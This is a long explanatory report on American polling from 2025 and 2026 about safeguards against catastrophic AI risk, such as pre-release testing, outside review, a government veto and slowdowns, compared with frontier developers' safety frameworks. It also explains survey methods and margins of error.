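# Public opinion on safeguards against AI catastrophe, compared with what frontier developers do

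## What is being compared, and how do pollsters measure it?

Pollsters in the United States regularly ask whether AI companies should have to test their most powerful models, let outsiders inspect them, or develop them more slowly. This report compares the answers with the companies' published policies and with what the companies do when a new model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Survey respondents are giving an opinion, usually about what the law should require, and they give up nothing by answering, whereas a company's safeguards are things it has promised or done, often without any legal duty, and they take some money and time.

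The comparison concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass harm through weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Many survey questions about AI have little to do with it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the exact questions and overall results of a survey. The survey asked about AI's effect on thirteen areas, including jobs, privacy, household utility costs and children's safety online, and none of them is a catastrophe in this sense. It also asked whether the government has done too little or too much to regulate AI, but a respondent who says "too little" may be thinking of any of those areas. Questions that name the danger are more relevant to the comparison. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI and favours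 regulation, describes questions that mention bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Respondents often see only a description such as "companies building the most powerful AI systems" and have to work out which companies and systems the pollster means.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Its main component is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a developer may set a threshold at the point where a model could give someone with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that ability and releases those that fall short under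 its normal rules. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has committed to do more, such as adding filters that stop the model from answering certain questions about pathogens, or guarding the model more closely against theft. The developer itself writes the threshold and usually judges whether a model has reached it. Frameworks differ considerably in what they contain.

### The safeguards that polls ask about

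Pollsters have asked about eight kinds of safeguard:

- pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the developer offers it to users
- independent review, which means testing or auditing by people who do not work for the developer
- publication of test results
- a government power to block a release
- limits on access, which keep a model or the hardware behind it from certain users or countries
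- a slowdown, which means developing more slowly
- a pause, which means stopping until some condition is met
- a ban, which means prohibiting development

Terms such as "independent review" and "power to block" cover proposals of very different strength. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from the commercial survey company Verasight, independent review means review by a third party before deployment. In the AI Policy Institute's questions on review, the federal government is the reviewer. The power to block also has a weaker and a stronger form. Verasight asked about federal authority to stop the release of a system "found to pose a risk", so a model is released unless officials find something wrong. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports on a question in which one option allowed the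 release of new models only after a government oversight board had certified them, which puts the burden of proof on the company.

Most poll questions about limiting access to AI concern foreign adversaries, while developers have limited access by choosing their customers. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), for example, includes one question on export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries, and another on cybersecurity rules to keep foreign governments out of American systems. In April 2026, the institute notes, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit security holes in common programs, only to vetted partners that work on defence.

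The last three safeguards in the list are the easiest to confuse. Questions about pace do not measure support for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a question on whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and someone can answer "too quickly" without wanting the government to step in. The AI Policy Institute offers respondents an option labelled "Ban" that describes a pause, because building more powerful systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research has proved them safe. Another of its statements, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, also describes a pause without using the word.

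### Who answers

Pollsters cannot question 260 million adults, so they question a thousand or two. How those people get into the sample matters more for accuracy than anything else about the survey, according to *Polling course overview*, an introduction by Keeter, a senior survey adviser at Pew Research Center.

A probability panel is a standing group of respondents recruited by random selection, typically by drawing home addresses from the Postal Service's nearly complete list and writing to them. Each address has a known chance of selection, which allows statisticians to calculate sampling error. Not everyone invited takes part, however. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports a panel recruitment rate of 24.9% and says that 29.7% of the members invited to the survey completed it. Multiplying these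 rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. In Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), for a survey of June 2026, the corresponding rate is 3%.

Response rates this low would make polls unreliable if respondents differed from everyone else in ways that pollsters could not correct. They correct what they can by weighting. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of adults but 48% of a sample. Each of them then counts as 60/48, or 1.25 persons, and each graduate as 40/52, or about 0.77. Pollsters do this for several traits at once, usually age, sex, race, education and region, and sometimes past vote. Weighting works only for traits that the pollster has measured and that have reliable population figures. Some distortion remains even after weighting. When Pew tested three probability panels in 2021, all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which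 suggests that they still overrepresented people active in civic life.

An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who come through online advertisements, websites that offer rewards, or their own enrolment. Nobody knows any person's chance of being in it, so pollsters rely entirely on weighting to make the sample resemble the country. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test that compared six online samples of about 5,000 people each with 28 figures from government surveys and official records. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The benchmarks were facts such as employment, health and voting. Opinions on AI policy have no official figures to check against, so the error in measuring them is unknown for both kinds of sample.

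One problem with opt-in samples is bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward. Many answer "yes" regardless of the question, an extreme form of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 respondents who came originally from a marketplace run by Cint, which also supplies the AI Policy Institute. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions. Across thirteen questions, an option drew on average 7 percentage points more when listed first than when listed last. Removing everyone who failed any of four trap questions cut the share answering "yes" that often to 1% and the advantage of being listed first to 3 points.

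That is fairly good news for pollsters who use attention checks, as the AI Policy Institute does, but Mercer also notes that many such checks miss most bogus respondents and confuse honest ones. An error of a few points can change the result on a close question but matters much less where opinion is lopsided.

Surveys also differ in whom they aim to represent. Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg interview adults. The AI Policy Institute interviews likely voters, and 95% of its June 2026 sample said they voted in 2024, whereas a third or more of the public typically does not vote even in presidential elections. Members of Congress have the most reason to listen to likely voters, but a sample of all adults is better for measuring what the public wants.

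### How pollsters put the question

Pollsters often ask support/oppose questions, in which the respondent judges a single proposal. The AI Policy Institute usually adds a sentence on what supporters say and another on what critics say, while Verasight's item on publishing test results gives only the proposal. Pollsters also ask agree/disagree questions, in which the respondent reacts to a statement, for example that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. This form is the most prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and a statement alone usually draws more agreement than the same statement beside a rival view. One of the institute's statements also combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, so a person who accepts only one of them cannot answer accurately.

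In a forced choice, the respondent picks between stated alternatives. This avoids respondents' tendency to agree with a statement, but the result depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute compares three policies in pairs: no regulation, mandatory guardrails, and a temporary prohibition, which it calls a ban. A respondent who picks the prohibition over no regulation may still prefer guardrails to both, which a single pairing cannot show.

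A "not sure" option affects the percentages from all three forms. If 60 people in 100 support a measure, 20 oppose it and 20 are unsure, support is 60% of everyone and 75% of those with an opinion. Annenberg includes unsure respondents when it calculates percentages. The AI Policy Institute offers "not sure" on its policy items, including the forced choices, so respondents can avoid choosing. Verasight's question on publishing test results had four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, so undecided respondents had to take a side or skip it. Percentages from questions with and without a "not sure" option are not directly comparable, especially on a subject that many respondents have hardly thought about.

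### What the margin of error includes

The margin of error printed with a poll concerns the luck of the draw. If a pollster drew many random samples in the same way, 95 out of 100 would give a result within that distance of the figure for the whole population. The formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of interviews, p is the share who gave a certain answer, and D is the design effect, which measures how much precision the survey loses, mainly through weighting. The factor 1.96 sets the 95% level. Pollsters put p at one half, where p(1 − p) reaches its largest value, 0.25, so that a single margin covers every result in the survey.

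Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026 had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67. For an answer that 50% of people give, the margin of error at 95% confidence is therefore 1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.25 / 1,320), or about 3.5 points. Without the design effect it would be 2.7 points. The 1,320 weighted interviews carry as much information as about 790 from a simple random sample. For an answer that 80% of people give, the margin shrinks to 2.8 points. For the survey's 157 independents, it is about 10 points, assuming the same design effect. The margin for a difference between two separate surveys of this size is roughly 5 points, so a shift of 3 points from one to the next may be due to chance.

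The margin-of-error calculation assumes probability sampling, as ABC News notes. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of ±4.2 points for its 1,007 volunteers. The formula gives ±3.1 without a design effect, so the institute has evidently made some allowance for weighting. But no such allowance can make up for the lack of random selection, so its margin is best treated as a rough guide.

Even for a random sample, the margin of error leaves out most of what can go wrong: people missing from the sampling list, people who refuse, differences between answering online and by telephone, bad guesses about who will vote, and the wording of the question. Election polls give some idea of the total error because they can be checked against the vote count. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their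 theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5%. He estimates that the real uncertainty is about double the published margin, and Pew Research Center gives the same rule of thumb. By that rule, Annenberg's margin of 3.5 points is closer to 7. Keeter is less worried about polls on issues, because an error of a few points in the balance between two parties hardly changes a result on which their supporters largely agree. None of this accounts for error from question wording, because there is no true value to measure it against.

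### Who runs the polls

The table sorts the main pollsters by method and, separately, by sponsor. Gallup, Pew, AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit their panels at random. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* explains. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of February is a typical example of its polls. Verasight combines random addresses and random text messages with online targeting. The last three rows are groups with a policy to promote: the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). FLI's February 2026 survey appears in its *AI Principles* (2026).

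| Pollster | Recruitment | Example from 2026 | Sponsor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | random | 3,488 adults, ±1.8 | takes no policy positions |
| Gallup | random | – | polling company, some work for partners |
| AP-NORC | random | 1,165 adults, ±3.7 | news agency and research organisation |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | random | 1,320 adults, ±3.5 | university centre |
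| The Economist/YouGov | opt-in | 1,551 adult citizens, ±3.3 | magazine and polling company |
| Verasight | mixed | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 | polling company |
| AI Policy Institute | opt-in | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 | favours regulation of advanced AI |
| FLI | web panels | 1,004 likely voters, ±4.7 | campaigns for limits on advanced AI |
| ARI | depends on the survey | – | lobbies for AI safeguards |

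A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a cause. The sponsor influences the results mostly by choosing the questions and the alternatives offered, which anyone can inspect when the group publishes its toplines, as the AI Policy Institute and FLI do. The AI Policy Institute also reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word and got very similar results. This is some evidence that its results do not depend on one supplier's volunteers. But both samples were opt-in and the wording was identical, so the check could not detect an error common to volunteer panels or a slant in the questions.

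## How many people want mandatory testing, outside review and a government veto?

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, between about two thirds and nine tenths of respondents supported these safeguards. The share varied with the safeguard, the sample and whether the pollster offered "not sure" as an answer. Opposition to any one safeguard was mostly below 20%.

### Rules in general

In spring 2025, Gallup asked US adults to choose between AI safety rules and faster development, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure.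 Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. SCSP worries more about losing a technological race than about reckless development, so its sponsorship is unlikely to explain the result.

Gallup's question covers data security as well as safety, so a respondent who fears stolen personal data would give the same answer as one who fears bioweapons. The word "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, but no federal law at the time required developers to test a frontier model, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. The 80% figure therefore indicates how people rank caution against speed, not how many support any one safeguard. Gallup also found that 97% agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but this is even weaker evidence because someone who would let each company write its own rules can agree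 too.

In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults (79 + 80 − 100) must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules. Gallup did not ask what they would give up if they could not have both. The September 2026 edition of the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a monthly survey of voters, came closer to that question. About two thirds of voters put the safe use of AI ahead of competition with China, according to Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), a press release from the marketing company behind the poll. This figure is only a rough guide, because the release does not print the question and describes it in two ways, once as being about safe use and once as being about a regulatory agency.

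Gallup and SCSP ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. Gallup's summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), covers AI use, trust and job training but has no new figure for the safety rules, so the 80% is best cited as a 2025 result.

Support is lower when pollsters ask about regulation without saying what it would do. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. In a Vanderbilt University poll of March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

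The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll shows the same difference within a single sample. In it, 58% of voters said there should be more AI regulations, while 74% supported a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. At least 16% of voters supported the agency without saying there should be more regulations. Perhaps an agency is easier to picture, or the word "bipartisan" made it attractive. Voters who do not know how much regulation exists may also find it hard to say whether there should be more.

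### Testing before release

In spring 2026 the White House was considering a formal government review of new AI models before their release, and two groups ran polls on the idea within days of each other. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, commissioned YouGov to interview 1,000 Americans on May 7. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of the voters polled supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral.

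The institute presented vetting as a White House proposal, so the answers mix opinions of testing with opinions of President Trump. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Kamala Harris voters. The institute then asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for their effect on children and families. Support was 88% and 87% respectively, and Trump and Harris voters hardly differed. Because these questions also differed in content, the comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning the White House. It suggests that the link to the president swayed some partisans, but that majority support did not depend on it.

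The institute also found majority support for testing for each of eleven kinds of harm, including harm to mental health, the elderly and privacy. Voters who support "safety testing" may therefore expect much more than a check for catastrophic risk. The order Trump then signed on June 2 was also weaker than the mandatory evaluation the institute describes, because it asked developers to submit models voluntarily. Shortly afterwards, 68% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute backed a formal government review before advanced models could be widely released, the Miami Herald reported.

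Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, polled 750 Republican voters through Morning Consult on May 8 to 10, with a margin of error of ±4 points. In the best-known result of its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% chose the statement "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems." Another 17% preferred that companies test their own systems voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards of either kind. *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, which Rocco wrote for ARI, also presents the poll as one of Republican voters only. The 71% therefore can't be generalized to the whole country, but it is good evidence that mandatory testing has majority support even among the voters one would most expect to resist new rules for business.

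In the same poll, 76% supported the plan to let the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, 12% opposed it and 11% were unsure. The question mentioned that Trump was considering the plan, which probably raised support among Republicans. The question on testing required by law mentioned no politician.

A requirement to test is weaker than a requirement to prove safety. A developer could meet the first by running tests and publishing bad results, but the second would keep a model off the market until the developer had made its case. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of 2,000 adults said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public", while 12% said they should not and 12% were unsure. Among the 1,700 registered voters, the split was 79% to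 10%.

Another question in that topline was whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users. It appears just before the question on proof of safety, so thinking about weapons may have raised support for proof among people who answered in that order. But only 63% said yes to the danger question, so at least 13% of adults would demand proof without having said that they expected danger.

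### Outside review and published results

In the Gallup survey, 72% of respondents said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should test its own. These figures add up to 157%, so respondents could pick several answers, and those who chose independent experts may also want companies to test their own systems.

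Verasight interviewed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It found that 89% supported legally requiring outside evaluators to check a company's most powerful systems before the company deploys them. The same share supported making companies publish their safety test results, with 55% strongly in favour, 34% in favour, 8% against and 3% strongly against.

These are the highest figures in any of the polls on safeguards, partly because Verasight offered no "not sure" answer and mentioned no cost. Support for publication was higher among people aged 65 and older, 96% of whom wanted it and 63% strongly, than among people under 30, at 83% and 47%. The difference between the parties was much smaller. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans support independent review.

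The ARI poll lends some support to the Republican figure. In that poll, 85% of Republican voters supported independent third-party audits to verify that advanced AI companies' systems are secure and pose no major national security risk. ARI did offer an "unsure" answer, which 8% chose. The two results were within two points of each other, although different companies ran the polls with different panels and questions.

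### A power to stop a release

Verasight measured 81% support and 19% opposition for a federal power to block a system found to pose a risk (the company's July summary gives 80% support, apparently because of rounding). Support was about 8 points lower than for publication or independent review in the same sample, and strong support was 45%, compared with 55% for publication. Some people who want test results published would therefore not let the government act on them.

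ARI's poll question set a stricter condition and proposed a milder power. ARI asked whether the government should be able to delay a new system's release until the risks had been addressed, if national security experts determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Among the Republican voters, 81% said yes, 8% said no and 10% were not sure. In Verasight's poll, 80% of Republicans supported its version.

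ARI also asked which of two approaches the government should take to risky AI systems. Half of the respondents chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose neither. The combined 91% overstates support for mandatory government review because the question had no option for voluntary testing. When ARI offered the same people that option, 29% chose voluntary testing or no testing standards. Because the FDA's review ends in approval or refusal, the two approaches are also hard to tell apart, and the split between them means little.

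The table lists the questions that let respondents support or reject a safeguard, and Gallup's trade-off question. The last column excludes unsure and neutral answers, which makes it easier to compare polls that offered those options with polls that didn't.

| Poll | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against | Unsure or neutral | For, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | adults | keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
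| Demand Progress, 2025 | 2,000 adults | companies must prove safety before release | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | voters among 1,000 Americans | White House plan to vet AI systems | 82% | 4% | 14% | 95% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | government tests for security risks before release | 76% | 12% | 11% | 86% |
| same poll | same | independent third-party audits | 85% | 7% | 8% | 92% |
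| same poll | same | government may delay a dangerous system | 81% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% | not offered | 89% |
| same poll | same | independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | not offered | 89% |
| same poll | same | government may block a risky system | 81% | 19% | not offered | 81% |

Among people who took a side, support ranges from 81% to 95%. Opt-in samples and respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements could shift these figures by several points, but not enough to turn a majority of 76% in favor and 12% opposed into a minority.

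### Whom people want in charge

Agreement is weaker on who should write the rules and enforce them. In the Gallup survey, 54% said the government should make rules for private AI companies, and 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. Respondents could evidently choose both. Only 16% would let each company make its own rules, as companies now do with their safety frameworks.

Navigator asked people in October 2026 to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the FDA with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, had 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the options.

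In the Navigator poll, 33% ranked a new agency among their favourites, while 74% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll supported a bipartisan agency. These results are compatible because people can accept an agency without ranking it among their favourites. Together, they suggest that a proposal for an agency would meet little resistance but that few people strongly want one.

In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Voters thus made little distinction between the roles of industry and the federal government. People can hold a company responsible for the safety of its product and still want someone else to inspect it, as they do with cars and food.

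*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to compare institutions. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults for it in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity, such as the US government or a non-profit, monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated this 6 or higher and 48% rated it 10.

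They then asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one answer from a randomly ordered list:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms each had moderate support. Yet 72% had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share had rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

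The researchers also estimated how the wish for monitoring relates to the choice of institution, holding age, sex, income and views on American and Chinese leadership constant. Their model, a multinomial logit, compares the odds of each answer with the odds of "none of the above":

log(P(institution) / P(none of the above)) = a + b × (importance of monitoring) + other terms

People who rate monitoring as more important are more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. The relation is strongest for a multinational partnership (b = 0.208). Each additional point on the importance scale multiplies the odds of choosing one by about 1.23, so someone who rates monitoring at 10 has about 2.8 times the odds of someone who rates it at 5. The same five-point difference multiplies the odds by about 1.7 for the US government (b = 0.111)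 and lowers them by almost 40% for private firms (b = −0.097). There is no detectable relation for a public-private partnership.

A weakness of the study is that it asks who should manage and operate AI systems, not who should inspect them. People who want the FDA to approve medicines do not usually want it to manufacture them, and people may likewise want a government veto over AI models without wanting the government to run them. Sargent and colleagues chose the wording because they thought the public would find it easier than abstract questions about governance. They also interpreted "none of the above" as declining to answer. That is plausible, but some respondents may have been rejecting every institution on the list, and the survey cannot separate the two groups.

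### A veto for a government that people distrust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of the 5,119 adults Pew interviewed between February 17 and 23, 2026 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 59% lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so at least 26% of adults lacked confidence in both.

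Four months later, 81% of Verasight's respondents supported giving the government a veto over AI releases. If both surveys are accurate, at least 67 + 81 − 100 = 48% of adults distrust the government to regulate AI but want it to have that veto. If we count only the 45% who strongly support the veto, the overlap is still at least 12%.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so at least about 47% must have given both answers.

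One reason is that confidence in the government depends on who runs it. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government as a regulator of AI. By February 2026, under Trump, those shares were 61% and 74%. Someone who distrusts the current administration can still want the government to have a power that later administrations will inherit. In Verasight's poll, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported a veto, although the parties differed by 13 points in their lack of confidence. Partisanship explains only part of the distrust, since majorities of both parties lacked confidence in both years.

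"Little confidence" can also mean that a respondent expects the government to do too little. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of adults conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Someone who thinks the government regulates too little has good reason both to report low confidence and to support stronger powers. People who think the government is incompetent, or who fear it would use a veto against companies it dislikes, have a better reason to oppose those powers. Pew's question does not distinguish these kinds of distrust, but Annenberg's result suggests that the complaint about too little regulation is much more common than the complaint about too much.

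Without a government veto, the company decides whether its model goes on sale. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Asked about the industry's own proposals for regulation, 43% said that they mainly serve the companies, and 9% said that they mainly protect the public. In a survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025, bipartisan majorities favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, though they found some merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Steven Kull, who directs the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, concluded from the survey that the public is wary of government regulation and warier still of AI without constraints.

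People may also picture experts, rather than officials, judging the technology. Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to the government as testers by 72% to 48%, and in ARI's question national security experts had to establish the threat before the government could delay anything. An arrangement in which outside experts test and the government enforces their findings would suit someone who trusts the experts' judgement but thinks it needs the state's authority behind it. None of these pollsters asked people to choose between that arrangement and a veto based on officials' own findings.

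Another possible explanation is that many people have not thought about the veto in detail. Verasight asked about a system already found to be risky, which few people would defend releasing. In practice, the company and the government often disagree about whether a system is risky. Anthropic and the US government were in such a dispute over a new model at the time of the survey, and Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether it was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while the other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

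## How many people want AI development slowed, paused or banned?

Headlines about polls on the pace of AI development often treat four different opinions as one: that AI is moving too fast, that developers should slow down, that they should stop until some condition is met, and that governments should ban AI development permanently. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, about two thirds of adults usually said that AI is moving too fast, and 55% called a slowdown a good thing. About two thirds supported a conditional pause. About 30% wanted nobody ever to build AI that far exceeds human ability, and very few wanted all AI development to end.

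People who think AI is moving too fast are comparing its speed with something else, such as how quickly workers can retrain or Congress can pass laws. They may want more help for workers and faster legislation rather than any change to the research. People who want a slowdown still want new models, but later or less often. They may oppose a pause because it would delay new medicines or let Chinese developers catch up. People who support a pause expect work to resume once a condition is met, so a ban would end work they want to continue.

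People who support a strict measure do not necessarily support milder ones, because pauses and bans usually cover only one kind of AI. Someone who wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans may be happy with how fast chatbots and medical software are improving.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI is advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question from September 24 to 28, and 64% said "too quickly", 8% said "too slowly" (Labow) and 27% said "about right" (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times).

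Between these two surveys, The Economist and YouGov asked about pace twice within a month. In the poll of May 9 to 11, 71% thought AI development was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In the poll of May 29 to June 1, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
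| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | none reported | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The apparent drop from 71% to 65% in three weeks is probably due to the answer options. The early May figures add up to 100%, so the pollster evidently offered no "not sure" answer or left it out of the percentages. Among people who gave a view, the share was higher in the later poll.

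AP-NORC's figure is about ten points below Pew's on that measure. AP-NORC's percentages include almost no undecided people, some of whom may have chosen the middle answer, as seems to have happened in the first YouGov poll. That does not explain why 8% said "too slow", four times Pew's share. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in the United States, which may have made some people think of competition with other countries.

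*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of 1,502 registered voters polled in September said AI is moving too fast, 14 points lower than AP-NORC's result in the same month. The poll's sponsor was more likely to want a high figure than a low one, because it is a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry opposed in his failed run for Congress. The gap is too large for sampling error alone, so much of it must come from the wording, the answer options or the restriction to registered voters.

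The polls also differ on who is most worried. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), but the gap was only 9 points in YouGov's first poll and 5 points in its second. In YouGov's first poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI is moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. YouGov's volunteers may differ from other people their age in how much they like technology, but neither pollster has tested that explanation. The overall result does not depend on that explanation, because a majority in every age group said "too fast" in both YouGov polls.

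Some coverage confuses surprise at the pace of AI development with disapproval of it, though people who are pleased with AI can also find it faster than expected. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that a slight majority of Americans in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected. TechRadar gave that figure as 51% and cited it alongside YouGov's 71% as evidence that Americans are uncomfortable with the pace.

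None of the pace questions asked what people feared would happen. In the Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues also found that a majority expected AI to put their personal information at risk. In YouGov's first poll, half of adults were very or somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on. Someone with either worry could answer "too fast" without having thought about bioweapons or loss of control. Answers to the pace questions are therefore good evidence of general unease about AI, but weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

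### Support for a slowdown

Reuters and Ipsos asked more directly about slowing AI development in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and 32% were not sure or did not answer. The majority for slowing was much smaller than the majorities for testing and outside review.

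AP-NORC's poll began four days after this one ended. If both are accurate, at least 9% of adults (64 − 55) think AI is moving too fast without calling a slowdown a good thing. The real share is probably larger, because some supporters of a slowdown may think today's pace is about right but worry about what comes next.

The Reuters/Ipsos question did not specify who would slow down, by how much, or whether developers in other countries would do the same. The timing may also have affected the answers, since 69% of respondents had been following reports that big AI developers themselves wanted slower progress and more oversight. Hearing the idea from the companies may have made it seem more reasonable to some people and more suspicious to others. A poll taken only afterwards cannot show which effect was stronger.

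CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it completely. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, with a margin of error of ±2.5 points. Most respondents thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. They also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. More of them wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. The results can't be compared exactly with the other polls because CBS News' written summary uses words such as "most" and "very few". But the poll supports the distinction between slowing AI and stopping it, because the same respondents favored the first and not the second.

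Many of these respondents seem to want the United States to slow down and also to move faster than China. The two wishes are compatible if China slows as well, or if the American lead is large enough that the country can give up part of it. Otherwise people would have to choose, and three other polls made them choose between speed and something like caution:

- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI develops safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.
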